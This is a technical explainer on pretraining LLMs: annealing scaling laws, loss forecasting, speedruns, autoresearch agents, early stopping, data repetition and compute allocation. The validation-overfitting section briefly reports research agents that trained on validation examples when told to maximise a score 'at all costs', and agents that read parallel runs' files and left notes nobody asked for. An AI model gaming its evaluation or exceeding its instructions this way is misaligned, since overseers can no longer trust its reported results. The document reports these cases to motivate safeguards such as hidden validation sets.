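The toy formula is a simplified version of a law that Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, fitted to real loss curves. "Annealing" is another word for learning-rate decay. The loss at step s is

L(s) = L₀ + A·S₁^(−α) − C·S₂

L₀ is the loss that would remain however long training went on. S₁ is the sum of the learning rates at all steps so far, which roughly tracks how far the weights have travelled, and A and α set how quickly travelling lowers the loss. S₂ measures the decay. If ηᵢ is the learning rate at step i, then

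mᵢ = λ·mᵢ₋₁ + (ηᵢ₋₁ − ηᵢ), and S₂ = Σ mᵢ

Each cut in the learning rate adds to m, which then decays by a factor of λ per step. The benefit of a cut therefore builds up over the steps that follow. Tissue and colleagues included this delay because the loss kept falling for a while after they stopped lowering the rate and began raising it. They set λ to 0.999, which spreads the effect over roughly a thousand steps.

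They fitted the law to two runs of a model with 594 million parameters, each 20,000 steps long, one at a constant rate and one that decayed along a cosine curve. With a peak rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, the result was

L = 2.628 + 0.429·S₁^(−0.550) − 0.411·S₂

At a constant learning rate for 20,000 steps, S₁ is 4 and S₂ is 0, giving a loss of 2.828. If the run instead holds that rate for 16,000 steps and lowers it steadily to zero over the last 4,000, S₁ drops to 3.6, which adds 0.012 to the loss, and S₂ rises to 0.151, which subtracts 0.062. The resulting loss is 2.778. By the same formula, a run at a constant rate would need about 34,000 steps to reach that loss. Comparing a decayed run with an undecayed one at equal tokens could therefore make one recipe look 70% faster than another when the two are otherwise identical.

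Tissue and colleagues used the two short runs to predict the loss curves of 60,000-step runs whose schedules were not in the fit. The mean error was impressively low, at about 0.2%. At a loss of 2.7, however, that is about 0.005 nats, which is larger than many of the gaps teams want to resolve. If two predictions have errors of the same sign, the errors partly cancel when the runs are compared, so the ranking can be more accurate than the mean error would imply.

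Luo and colleagues refined the decay term in their multi-power law:

L(t) = L₀ + A·(S₁ + S_W)^(−α) − Σₖ B(ηₖ₋₁ − ηₖ)·[1 − (1 + C·ηₖ^(−γ)·Sₖ)^(−β)]

S_W is the sum of learning rates during warm-up, S₁ is the sum since then, and Sₖ is the sum from step k to the current step t. Each cut in the rate lowers the loss in proportion to the cut's size. The bracket starts near zero just after the cut and approaches one as training continues. It follows a power law, so in the long run it approaches one more slowly than the exponential in the earlier formula. This matched the behavior observed after sudden drops in the rate. On unseen schedules, this formula's average error was 0.0039, 0.0038 and 0.0053 nats for models of 25, 100 and 400 million parameters. The formula of Tissue and colleagues had errors of 0.0047, 0.0068 and 0.0071 on the same tests. Loss varies by 0.001 between seeds, which limits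 how accurate any such prediction can be.

Both laws save compute by using the whole loss curve. The older method fits a curve to final losses only, so every data point requires a complete run. Luo and colleagues used two runs of 24,000 steps to predict the loss of a 400-million-parameter model at 128,000 steps. Those runs took about a fifth of the compute of the six they used for the older method, and the prediction error was less than a third as large. Luo and colleagues also searched for the schedule with the lowest predicted loss. It held the learning rate steady and then dropped it nearly to zero, and in real runs its loss was more than 0.02 nats lower than the usual cosine schedule's.

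*Puro-2B* (2026) applies the multi-power law to an "effective" learning rate for one group of weights, and *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) adds the S₂ term to a law for models that learn from images and text. But the constants in these laws hold only for a given peak learning rate, batch size and model. The laws are well suited to choosing a schedule but less useful for choosing a peak rate, since each candidate rate would need its own fit.

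### A curve shape shared across model sizes

Small models can supply the missing information if their loss curves have the same shape as those of large models. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) found this shared shape in transformers of about 10 to 80 million parameters, trained to predict chess moves and the pixels of small images (*Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*). For each run, they measured progress as a share of total training, subtracted the irreducible loss from the loss curve, and divided the result by its final value. The rescaled curves matched almost exactly. During learning-rate decay, they differed less between model sizes than between seeds for a single model. The curves no longer matched when the researchers scaled the learning rate or the amount of data badly.

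Bergsma and colleagues extended the result to language models of up to 3.9 billion parameters. In their experiments the shape depended on the learning-rate schedule, the number of tokens per parameter, and a quantity τ that describes how long the optimiser averages over past updates, as a share of the run:

τ = B/(η·w·D)

where B is the batch size in tokens, η the peak learning rate, w the weight decay and D the number of training tokens. Sweeps usually change τ by accident. When they varied the batch size and left the weight decay alone, the curves crossed. When they adjusted the weight decay to keep τ constant, the curves stayed in order, and they could pick the best batch size at 25% of training.

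If τ has to vary, they predict each run's final loss. For each large candidate, they train a small model with the same schedule, tokens per parameter and τ, and divide the small model's loss curve by its final loss to get a reference shape. They then train each large candidate part of the way and find the final loss that best lines up its partial curve with the reference.

Suppose that 30% of the way through training, the small model's loss is 1.12 times its final value under setting A and 1.08 times under setting B. At the same point, the large model's loss is 2.80 under A and 2.75 under B. Successive halving would keep B because its current loss is lower, but the predicted final losses are 2.80/1.12 = 2.50 for A and 2.75/1.08 = 2.55 for B.

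Bergsma and colleagues used this method to choose settings almost as good as the true best, after 30% of training at 1.7 billion parameters and after 10% at 3.3 billion. Stopping eight candidates at 30% and finishing only the chosen one takes 3.1 full runs instead of 8, plus the small runs, which use about a thousandth of the compute at these sizes. A reference shape also helps find faults. In one of their runs, a numerical error in the code that computes the loss made the loss start to drift from its reference about 60% of the way through, while the smoothed loss curve showed a rise only after 90%.

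### Forecasts from configurations and code

Newer forecasting methods use more than the loss curve. In *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz*, Zhang (2026) trained a language model on public training logs to predict a run's final loss from its full list of settings. The model's errors were 20–40% lower than those of a scaling law that uses only model size and amount of data, including on runs with up to ten times the compute of any in the logs.

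In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave general-purpose language models the first 20% of the curve from a real training run, along with the run's settings, description and code, and asked them to predict the rest. On 150 pretraining runs, Claude Opus 5's error was 70% lower than the error from assuming that the loss would stay constant. A program given only the numbers reduced the error by 66%, so the extra information added little on smooth loss curves. They also retrained Zhang's predictor on their own collection of runs. Its error reduction fell from 79% to 28% when they removed the other runs in each test run's sweep from the training data, which suggests that much of its accuracy came from training on closely related runs.

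The extra information matters more when something will change later in training. Zhao and colleagues trained 72 runs of a 124-million-parameter model, covering three learning rates and two lengths of final decay, with and without a code change that froze the token embeddings partway through, and used six seeds for each combination. In the 36 pairs that differed only in the code change, the run that was ahead at 20% of training won 46% of the time, which is about chance. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 picked the winner every time from a description of the change. This test was easier than it sounds, because freezing the embeddings raised the loss by about 0.116 nats, so always picking the run without the freeze would get every pair right. For pairs that differed in the length of the decay, Claude Opus 5 was right 73% of the time.

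In a replay of ten earlier pretraining sweeps, Zhao and colleagues continued only the run that GPT-5.6 Sol forecast to finish best. On average, the gap between that run's final loss and the best final loss was within 1% of the sweep's range. Continuing the current leaders matched this only if a quarter or half of the runs were kept, so using the forecasts saved 34% to 43% of the training compute. There was no such saving on fine-tuning or reinforcement learning sweeps.

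### The nanoGPT speedrun

In the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, entrants try to train a language model to a validation loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web text, as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. According to the contest's page, *Modded-NanoGPT*, the target comes from AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of GPT-2, which took 45 minutes.

*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* records that the record had fallen to 3 minutes by January 2025 and to 2 minutes 20 seconds later that year. In May 2026, *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) reported a time of 81.2 seconds. The entrants added small adjustable gates to the model's attention layers, which lowered the loss enough to cut 30 training steps and save 0.6 seconds. In June, Wang (2026) reported that an "AI-for-AI" project had reduced the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds.

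Fixing a target loss and comparing the time taken to reach it avoids having to decide how much 0.003 nats matters, since any improvement shows up as time saved. Results still depend partly on luck. A recipe whose average loss is exactly the 3.28 target will reach it in about half of its runs, so one success is weak evidence for a record. Prime Intellect, a company that had AI agents work on a version of the contest that counts steps instead of time, led its report with the results that were "statistically valid".

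Tuning matters here as much as in other optimiser tests. An entrant quoted on Backlist got Muon to the target in 3,250 steps instead of 3,325 just by choosing better hyperparameters, and warned that weak baselines "can make any idea look promising". The contest also selects for changes that help one small model in a very short run. Muon was one of the changes behind the early records, but Wen and colleagues found that its advantage, among others, shrank in larger models.

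### Autoresearch

In Karpathy's autoresearch, released in 2026, an AI agent runs the whole search. It edits the training script of a small language model, trains the model for exactly five minutes, and checks the validation loss in bits per byte. If the loss is lower than the best so far, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise, it goes back to the previous version. According to techntrek (2026), the agent may change only the training script, not the data or evaluation code. It runs about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 overnight.

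*Karpathy Autoresearch Explained* reports that the loss fell from 0.9979 to 0.9697 bits per byte in one run of 126 experiments. A longer run tried about 700 changes, and gu-log's *AI agent started tuning hyperparameters on its own* reports that about 20 of them worked together and carried over to a larger model. Changes found on a 12-layer model cut the time to train a 24-layer model to GPT-2's level from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. This speedup is better evidence that the changes were real improvements than the drop in loss is, because changes that won by luck would probably not have helped a different model.

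When runs are compared after equal training time instead of equal tokens, a change that slows each step has to lower the loss enough to make up for training on fewer tokens. This is reasonable if time is the team's main constraint. But the best recipe then depends on the hardware, and five-minute runs favour settings that suit short training.

An agent that keeps any edit that lowers the loss can also keep edits that only had a lucky seed. Suppose 100 edits in a row have no effect and the results differ only by chance. The k-th run in a series has a 1/k chance of being the best so far, so the agent keeps 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/101, or about 4.2, edits on average. The stored best loss ends up about 2.5 standard deviations below the recipe's true average, so a small real improvement may fail to beat it. The New Guard describes an overnight run of 94 experiments in which the agent discovered that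 its own analysis was statistically meaningless.

### Overfitting the validation set

Repeating a run with new seeds shows whether it won because of its seed, but not whether the recipe happens to suit the documents in the validation set, because every repeat uses the same documents. Suppose 100 recipes are equally good, and the choice of documents shifts each one's measured loss by about 0.001 nats. The recipe with the lowest loss will then seem about 0.0025 nats better than it is. An agent that repeatedly picks the winners and builds on them can add to this error each round, even though no model has trained on the validation text.

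The error can become very large when the validation set is small. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent looked for a way to predict an AI model's score on 107 computer tasks from its results on 32 of them. It developed its methods using results from six models. Over 34 attempts, its validation error fell from 2.43 to 0.01 percentage points, while its error on an unseen seventh model rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

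The evidence on overfitting to the validation set is more reassuring for language models, whose validation sets contain millions of tokens. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) ran research agents on eight tasks for up to several hundred rounds each. One task was to train a small GPT, with 5 million tokens for validation and another 5 million hidden from the agent. When the agents received only a score for each model, results on the validation and unseen sets stayed close on all eight tasks. The researchers attribute this to good recipes being short. A fresh agent could reproduce the GPT result from a 16-token summary naming choices such as the optimiser and batch size, and a summary that short can hold little information about quirks of the validation text.

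Bertran and colleagues gave agents direct access to the validation examples and told them to maximise the score "at all costs". At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unseen data, often because the agent had trained on the validation examples. Telling agents to stay away from something may not be enough to stop them using it. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) describes agents that read a parallel run's work through shared files and left notes for future runs, which nobody had asked them to do. In that study, too, agents scored differently on the data they had optimised against, but the differences disappeared on held-out data.

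The remedy is a second validation set that plays no part in the search. Before the first experiment, the team stores this set where the agent can't reach it and checks that it shares no near-duplicates with the first. After the search, the team retrains a handful of finalists with new seeds and uses the second set to choose between them. If the team resumes the search because it dislikes the result, it needs a new second set, because the old one has now influenced the search. The team can also limit the feedback the agent gets during the search. Bertran and colleagues told agents only whether each model beat the best so far, and these agents did at least as well on unseen data as agents that received full scores.

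*AIRA_2* (2026), a system of research agents for machine-learning competitions, uses 80% of the labelled data for training, 10% to guide the search and 10% to choose the final entry. With this split, its average leaderboard position rose from the 72nd percentile after 24 hours of searching to the 76th after 72 hours. When the agents instead evaluated their work on splits they had made themselves, the average position stayed at about the 57th percentile. The two setups differ in several ways, however, and the paper suggests that noisy evaluation, more than true overfitting, may explain why earlier agents got worse as they searched for longer.

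## Deciding when to stop training

To decide when to stop training, a team that repeats its data looks for the point where validation loss is lowest. If all the data is new, the team instead weighs the next drop in loss against the compute needed to achieve it.

### Patience and Prechelt's rules

Real validation loss curves wobble, so the first rise doesn't reliably mean that training should stop. Prechelt's *Early Stopping* shows a small network whose validation loss passed through 16 local minima before severe overfitting began at about epoch 400. The loss was lowest at epoch 205.

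The usual rule, called patience, is to stop training once n checks have passed without a new lowest validation loss. The software documentation on JuliaHub lists this rule as NumberSinceBest, with a default n of 6.

Prechelt tested three other rules. The GL rule, for "generalisation loss", measures how far the validation loss V has risen above its lowest value so far, in per cent, and stops the run when the rise exceeds a threshold:

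GL(t) = 100 × (V(t) / lowest V so far − 1)

The PQ rule divides GL by P, the recent progress of the training loss, and stops the run when the quotient exceeds a threshold. Prechelt's reasoning was that a rise in validation loss is more likely to reverse while the training loss is still falling quickly. Over the last k epochs, progress is

P(t) = 1000 × (mean training loss / lowest training loss − 1)

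The UP rule stops the run when validation loss has risen at s checks in a row, regardless of the size of the rises. Prechelt checked every five epochs. Whichever rule ends the run, the team keeps the weights that had the lowest validation loss, not the latest ones.

Here is an invented run. The training losses cover the five epochs up to each check.

| Epoch | Validation loss | Mean training loss | Lowest training loss | GL | P | GL/P |
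|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3.40 | 3.42 | 3.32 | 0 | 30.1 | 0 |
| 20 | 3.45 | 3.24 | 3.17 | 1.47 | 22.1 | 0.07 |
| 25 | 3.38 | 3.11 | 3.06 | 0 | 16.3 | 0 |
| 30 | 3.41 | 3.02 | 2.99 | 0.89 | 10.0 | 0.09 |
| 35 | 3.40 | 2.96 | 2.94 | 0.59 | 6.8 | 0.09 |
| 40 | 3.44 | 2.92 | 2.90 | 1.78 | 6.9 | 0.26 |
| 45 | 3.47 | 2.89 | 2.88 | 2.66 | 3.5 | 0.77 |
| 50 | 3.52 | 2.87 | 2.86 | 4.14 | 3.5 | 1.18 |

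GL with a threshold of 1 stops the run at epoch 20 and returns the weights from epoch 15, which have a loss of 3.40. A patience of three checks stops it at epoch 40, PQ with a threshold of 0.5 at epoch 45, and UP with s = 3 at epoch 50. These three rules all return the weights from epoch 25, which have a loss of 3.38. Training for 40 epochs instead of 20 therefore lowers the loss by 0.02, and training beyond epoch 40 does not lower it further.

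Prechelt found a similar trade-off in 1,296 runs on 12 small problems. The slower rules gave about 4% lower test error than the faster ones and took about four times as long. No type of rule was much better than the others. But his largest dataset had only 7,200 examples, so his thresholds need adjusting for language models. At a loss of 3, a GL threshold of 1 allows a rise of 0.03 nats, ten times the gap at which Wen and colleagues would change a hyperparameter.

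### How much more fresh data would gain

These rules have little to detect when a model sees each text only once, because training and validation loss then fall together. Amari, Murata and colleagues found in a statistical analysis that early stopping gains little with very many examples, even when the best moment to stop is known.

The team can instead estimate what more tokens would gain. In the usual scaling law, training on D tokens instead of unlimited data adds B/D^β to the loss. Going from D₁ to D₂ tokens therefore lowers the loss by

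B/D₁^β − B/D₂^β

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, fitted B = 16,597 and β = 0.435 to single-pass runs of models with up to 600 million parameters. With these constants, limited data adds 0.685 nats to the loss at 12 billion tokens. Doubling to 24 billion lowers the loss by 0.178, and doubling again to 48 billion lowers it by another 0.132. Each doubling reduces the loss by 74% as much as the previous one and requires twice as many extra tokens.

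The gain from another billion tokens is the slope of the curve, βB/D^(β+1), multiplied by a billion. It drops from 0.025 nats at 12 billion tokens to 0.009 at 24 billion and 0.003 at 48 billion. A team that wants at least 0.005 nats per extra billion should stop at about 37 billion tokens.

The team has to choose that threshold by judging what a lower loss is worth to it. It should also fit the constants to its own runs. Qin and colleagues' formula is typically off by about 4% of the loss on their own single-pass runs, which is more than 0.1 nats at a loss of 2.7.

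### Planning the decay

The scaling law predicts the loss of a run that has finished its learning-rate decay, so a team that stops before the decay ends can't expect to get that loss. For example, a cosine schedule that ends at zero is still at half its peak learning rate halfway through training.

Holding the learning rate steady and lowering it only near the end lets a team wait longer before deciding when to stop, but the team still has to reserve tokens for the decay. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, lowered the rate over the final 10% of each run. On that schedule, a run that has to end at 100 billion tokens must begin its decay at 90 billion.

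A team that hasn't decided when to stop training can save checkpoints and decay the learning rate on a copy of each. Suppose it saves checkpoints at 45 and 90 billion tokens and decays the copies over 5 and 10 billion tokens. This produces finished models at 50 and 100 billion tokens, while the original can continue at the full learning rate. If the second model's loss is 0.10 nats lower than the first's, doubling the tokens again should lower the loss by about another 0.074 nats, using Qin and colleagues' β. The team can then decide whether that improvement is worth training on another 100 billion tokens.

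The loss before decay is sometimes a good enough guide. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight recipes for repeated data before and after decay. The lowest loss changed by at most 0.017 nats for seven of them, but it fell by 0.086 nats for the eighth, which moved that recipe ahead of another.

### Loss spikes and when to roll back

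A loss spike is a sudden jump in the loss, often after an update that moved the weights too far. The team should check the loss on its fixed validation set, because one unusual batch can raise the training loss without harming the model. If validation loss has jumped too, it may still return to its earlier trend if training continues.

If the loss settles above its earlier course after a spike, the team can compare the number of steps needed to make up the difference with the number it would repeat by going back to an earlier checkpoint. Suppose the loss was falling by 0.002 nats per thousand steps before the spike and now runs 0.02 nats above its earlier course. Training needs about 10,000 more steps to make up the difference. If the last good checkpoint is 3,000 steps old, going back takes fewer steps. If the gap is only 0.002 nats, carrying on takes fewer, at about 1,000. If the gap is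 still closing, the team has reason to wait before deciding.

Rerunning the same batches from the same checkpoint can cause the same loss spike. A team that returns to an earlier checkpoint therefore needs to change something, for example by skipping the batches around the spike, lowering the learning rate or limiting the size of updates more tightly.

Spikes can also trigger a stopping rule by mistake. A jump in validation loss from 2.80 to 3.50 gives a GL of 25, far above any of Prechelt's thresholds. PQ is less sensitive to spikes, because a spike in training loss also raises P. For example, training losses of 2.80, 2.80, 3.50, 2.90 and 2.82 over five epochs give a P of 59, so if validation loss is still 2% above its minimum after the fifth epoch, GL/P is only 0.03.

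A run can keep improving for a long time despite repeated spikes in its validation loss. One of Chen and colleagues' recipes had such spikes and reached its lowest validation loss at epoch 292.

### How many times to repeat the data

For several years the standard reference on repetition was Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models of up to 9 billion parameters and fitted a formula for how much fresh data the repeated data is worth:

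effective tokens = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. With 100 billion unique tokens, four epochs (400 billion tokens in total) are equivalent to 372 billion fresh tokens, and 16 epochs (1,600 billion in total) are equivalent to 1,048 billion. More epochs can't raise the fresh-token equivalent above 1,600 billion.

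This work is the source of the common advice that repeating data for up to four epochs does almost no harm. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs had a final validation loss only 0.5% higher than that of a model trained on unique data. At a loss of 2.5, that would be about 0.012 nats, which is small but larger than some of the gaps used to choose between training recipes.

Under the formula, the loss levels off but never rises. Muennighoff and colleagues did see it rise, for example in models trained for 44 epochs, whose final losses the formula greatly underestimated. They left the rise out of the formula because they expected that suitable regularisation (methods that discourage a model from fitting its training data too closely) could prevent it.

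Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added a penalty for overfitting. In its simplest form, their law is

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P·R·N/U

N is the number of parameters, and P is now a constant that measures how badly the recipe overfits. The first three terms are the ordinary scaling law, with repeated tokens counted as fresh. The penalty grows with each repeat, and it grows faster for large models and small datasets. The loss is lowest when one more repeat would add as much to the penalty as it takes off the data term:

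(1 + R)^(1+β) = βB·U^(1−β) / (P·N)

With Qin and colleagues' β of 0.435, doubling the model size lowers the best number of epochs by 38%. Min fitted a separate formula to the best stopping points in her own experiments, and it also gives a 38% reduction. Doubling the unique data raises the best number of epochs by 31% in the first formula and 43% in Min's. The close match on model size may be partly luck, since β comes from a third set of experiments. Lovelace and colleagues also fitted a more accurate version of their law in which the penalty rises faster than linearly with R.

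The best number of epochs also depends on the training recipe. Raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 lowered Lovelace and colleagues' P by about 70%. Strong weight decay raised the loss in a single pass, so it helped only with enough repetition. With 250 million unique tokens and 10¹⁹ FLOP, the best choice under their law was two epochs of a 3-billion-parameter model at the usual weight decay, and six epochs of a 1-billion-parameter model at the stronger one. The smaller model reached a lower perplexity than the larger one, 20.34 compared with 23.13.

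The best epoch to stop at depends on the training recipe, and a rule such as "stop after four epochs" can't suit all of the recipes that Min tested. Min trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on a billion unique tokens, tuning the learning rate and weight decay for each batch size. Validation loss was lowest after 8 epochs (3.124) with batches of 512 sequences, and after 20 epochs (2.977) with batches of 64. Min thinks the noisier updates from small batches act as regularisation. The lowest loss fell to 2.946, at epoch 32, when Min also packed the documents into new sequences for each epoch, shared one set of weights between the model's input and output embeddings, and applied weight decay to those weights. For a model with 153 million parameters, the best epoch moved from 40 to 112 and then to 240.

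The loss curve is so flat near its minimum that the minimum's exact position hardly matters. Min therefore fits a curve to the losses and aims for the earliest epoch with a loss within 0.001 nats of the fitted minimum. For her middle-sized model on a billion tokens, the fitted minimum is at epoch 95, but the model reaches this target at about epoch 75. Time may also run out before a model reaches its target. Extrapolated to 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion unique tokens, Min's formulas give 214 epochs, which would take more than 22 years on about 6,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Min treats this as an illustration because it is so far beyond the range of her experiments.

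### Changing the text between repeats

Altering the text on each pass is another way to get more from a fixed corpus. Chen and colleagues trained a 150-million-parameter model on only 75 million tokens. Without alterations, its validation loss reached a minimum of 4.015 at epoch 16 and then rose steadily. Replacing 15% of the input tokens with random ones lowered the minimum to 3.841, at epoch 28.

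The best recipe replaced 5% of the tokens, reversed half of the sequences, and sometimes trained the model to predict a token up to five places ahead instead of the next one. The loss reached its minimum of 3.805 at epoch 68. Raising the replacement rate to 15% in this recipe delayed the minimum to epoch 292, but the minimum was higher, at 3.879. So a recipe that delays overfitting longer doesn't necessarily produce a better model.

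Qin and colleagues compared repetition with training on paraphrases written by another model. They let R* vary with model size and data per parameter, and found that it shrinks as either grows. At 20 unique tokens per parameter, they estimated that R* for repetition is about 14 for a model with 30 million parameters and about 4 for one with 600 million. Paraphrasing was worth more than repetition for models below about 50 million parameters, and less above about 190 million. Extrapolating to larger models, they found that the four-epoch rule holds only near 3 billion parameters at 20 unique tokens per parameter, and that larger models should repeat data fewer times.

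Qin and colleagues found that validation loss levelled off with repetition, whereas Lovelace and colleagues found that it rose. Tuning may explain much of the difference. Qin and colleagues searched for the learning rate and weight decay that gave the lowest validation loss, while Lovelace and colleagues kept every setting except weight decay fixed. But tuning does not always prevent the rise, because Min tuned both settings and the loss still reached a minimum and then rose.

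### Can a model improve while its loss rises?

Benchmark results can keep improving after validation loss starts to rise. To explain why, *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* follows a billion-parameter model through 64 epochs on 1.5 billion tokens. As the loss rose, the model gave lower probabilities to both the right and the wrong answers in multiple-choice benchmarks. The probabilities of the wrong answers fell more, so the model kept getting better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

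A small example shows how loss and accuracy can rise together. Suppose a model answers questions with two options each. It gives the right answer a probability of 0.7 on 80% of the questions and 0.2 on the other 20%. Its accuracy is 80%, and its loss is

−(0.8 × ln 0.7 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) = 0.61

After more training, it gives the right answer 0.95 on 90% of the questions and 0.001 on the other 10%. Accuracy has risen to 90%, but the loss is now

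−(0.9 × ln 0.95 + 0.1 × ln 0.001) = 0.74

The confident mistakes contribute 0.69 of that 0.74. The model now gets more answers right, but it assigns much too high a probability to its wrong ones.

A team can test for overconfidence by dividing the log-odds of every prediction by the same number, which makes the predictions less extreme. In the example, dividing by 2.5 turns 0.95 into 0.76 and 0.001 into 0.06. The loss drops to 0.52, below the original 0.61, and every answer stays the same. If no divisor brings a real model's loss back below its earlier minimum, overconfidence alone doesn't explain the rise. The team should choose the divisor using different text from the text used to measure the resulting loss.

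Benchmark scores eventually fall if training continues, and a rise in validation loss can be an early sign of this. In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025), an ordinary language model's validation loss began to rise at about 10,000 steps, and its scores on HellaSwag and on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, began to decline at about 30,000.

Qin and colleagues' results seem to suggest the opposite. They plotted benchmark results against validation loss for models of different sizes, trained on repeated or paraphrased data, and all the models fell on a single curve. This held for average accuracy on five benchmarks and for loss on the reference answers to other benchmarks. They conclude that validation loss predicts downstream performance whether a team repeats its data or paraphrases it.

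The two findings conflict less than they appear to. When a model's loss falls and then rises, it reaches the same value twice, for example 3.5 at epochs 10 and 60. If accuracy is higher the second time, no single curve that predicts accuracy from loss can fit both checkpoints. Qin and colleagues tuned their runs for low validation loss, and the losses levelled off, so they probably had few checkpoints far past the minimum. Their curve is good evidence for well-tuned runs that stop near the minimum, but weak evidence about what happens if training continues.

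The validation text may also matter. Qin and colleagues held out documents from their training corpus. The web-trained models in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* mostly trained on the Nemotron-CC corpus, but the paper measured their validation loss on C4. Some of the rise in loss could therefore come from the models specialising increasingly in text like Nemotron-CC's. That can't be the whole explanation, because the paper reports the same widening gap between right and wrong answers for both in-domain and out-of-domain training data.

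Even among tuned runs, a model with higher validation loss can score better on benchmarks. Min tested DiLoCo, a method in which groups of chips train separate copies of a model and merge them at intervals. After 5,722 update steps, the DiLoCo model had a validation loss of 3.128, compared with 3.091 for an ordinary run with smaller batches. Yet the DiLoCo model scored higher on HellaSwag (45.8% against 40.7%) and on an average of eight benchmarks (47.0% against 45.7%). Its loss on the benchmark answers was also higher, at 1.344 bits per byte against 1.308. Overconfidence would produce this pattern, although Min did not test that explanation. She describes such disagreements as rare.

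When training repeats data, it makes sense to tune the recipe by validation loss but to save checkpoints well past the point where that loss is lowest, and to run benchmarks on several of them. If the later checkpoints score better by more than the noise between checkpoints, the team can use one of them. The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss is the safer choice when the model's probabilities will be used directly, for example to decide which answers a person should check.

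### When patience runs out too soon

Validation results sometimes improve long after progress seems to have stopped. In grokking, a network fits its training examples almost perfectly while doing little better than chance on new ones, then learns to handle the new ones after much more training. The classic examples are small networks learning arithmetic-like tasks. In epoch-wise double descent, the validation error falls, rises and then falls again.

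Any patience rule can end a run before such a recovery. Suppose the loss reaches 3.4 at epoch 20, climbs to 3.6, and doesn't fall below 3.4 again until epoch 150. A patience of less than 130 epochs would end the run too soon. The law fitted by Lovelace and colleagues wouldn't predict the recovery either, because it allows for only one minimum. They note that it does not cover double descent.

The language models described here show little sign of a second fall in validation loss. Chen and colleagues trained most of their recipes for 100 epochs and some for much longer, and report that every run eventually overfitted, after which the loss rose steadily. A team that suspects a late recovery can train one small model far past its minimum loss, which takes much less compute than increasing the patience of every large run.

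## Dividing compute between model size and data

Developers fit scaling laws to small runs and use them to decide how to divide a large run's compute between model size and data. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes this decision as the core of the subject.

### The procedure

Suppose a team has 10²³ FLOP for its final run. It could proceed like this:

1. Choose five small budgets, for example 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.
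2. Train about seven model sizes at each budget. Since compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, the size determines the amount of data. At 10¹⁸ FLOP, a model with 80 million parameters gets 2.1 billion tokens, and one with 40 million gets 4.2 billion.
3. Measure every run's final validation loss on the same held-out text, and fit a formula to the results.
4. Use the formula to predict the losses of two or three model sizes at 10²¹ FLOP, then train them and compare.
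5. If the predictions were good, refit the formula with all the runs and calculate the best size for 10²³ FLOP.

The 35 small runs take about 1% of the final run's compute, and three test runs add another 3%.

### The formula

The usual formula comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained more than 400 models for a study published in 2022:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β the extra loss from limited data. The fitted values of the five constants, E, A, B, α and β, hold only for the kind of model, training data and validation text used in the fit. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) points out that the formula was calibrated on single-pass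 training with plenty of data.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the formula to 240 of DeepMind's runs and got

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

With these constants, doubling the model size removes 21% of the size term, and doubling the data removes 22% of the data term.

To find the best size for a budget C, replace D with C/(6N), so that the loss depends only on N:

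L(N) = E + A/N^α + B·(6N/C)^β

As N grows, the second term falls and the third rises. The loss is lowest where the slope is zero, which happens when

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At that point, 1% more parameters would lower the loss by as much as 1% more data. Solving for N gives

N* = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)) · (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

For 10²¹ FLOP, the first factor is 0.1196 and the second is 2.32 × 10¹⁰. The best model therefore has about 2.8 billion parameters and trains on 60 billion tokens, or about 22 tokens per parameter. Its predicted loss is 1.817 + 0.250 + 0.238 = 2.306.

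The exponent β/(α+β) is 0.513, so the best model size grows slightly faster than the square root of compute. At 10²³ FLOP, the formula gives 29 billion parameters and 570 billion tokens. The ratio of tokens to parameters changes little as compute grows, which is why many developers use 20 tokens per parameter.

### Equal-compute curves

A team can also find the best size without fitting all five constants. The IsoFLOP method ("iso" meaning equal) plots loss against model size for runs with the same compute. Here are the losses that the refitted formula gives at 10²¹ FLOP:

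| Parameters, billions | Tokens, billions | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 240 | 2.366 |
| 1.39 | 120 | 2.320 |
| 2.78 | 60 | 2.306 |
| 5.56 | 30 | 2.321 |
| 11.1 | 15 | 2.367 |

For each budget, the team fits a parabola to the losses,

L = p(log N)² + q·log N + r

and takes its lowest point, log N = −q/(2p), as the best size. It then plots these best sizes against compute, with both axes logarithmic, and extends the line to the final budget. The slope of the line is the exponent β/(α+β).

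The curve is quite flat near its minimum. A model half or twice the best size has a loss only 0.015 nats higher, and the best-sized model could reach that loss with about 16% less compute. For a model a quarter or four times the best size, the saving would be about half of the compute.

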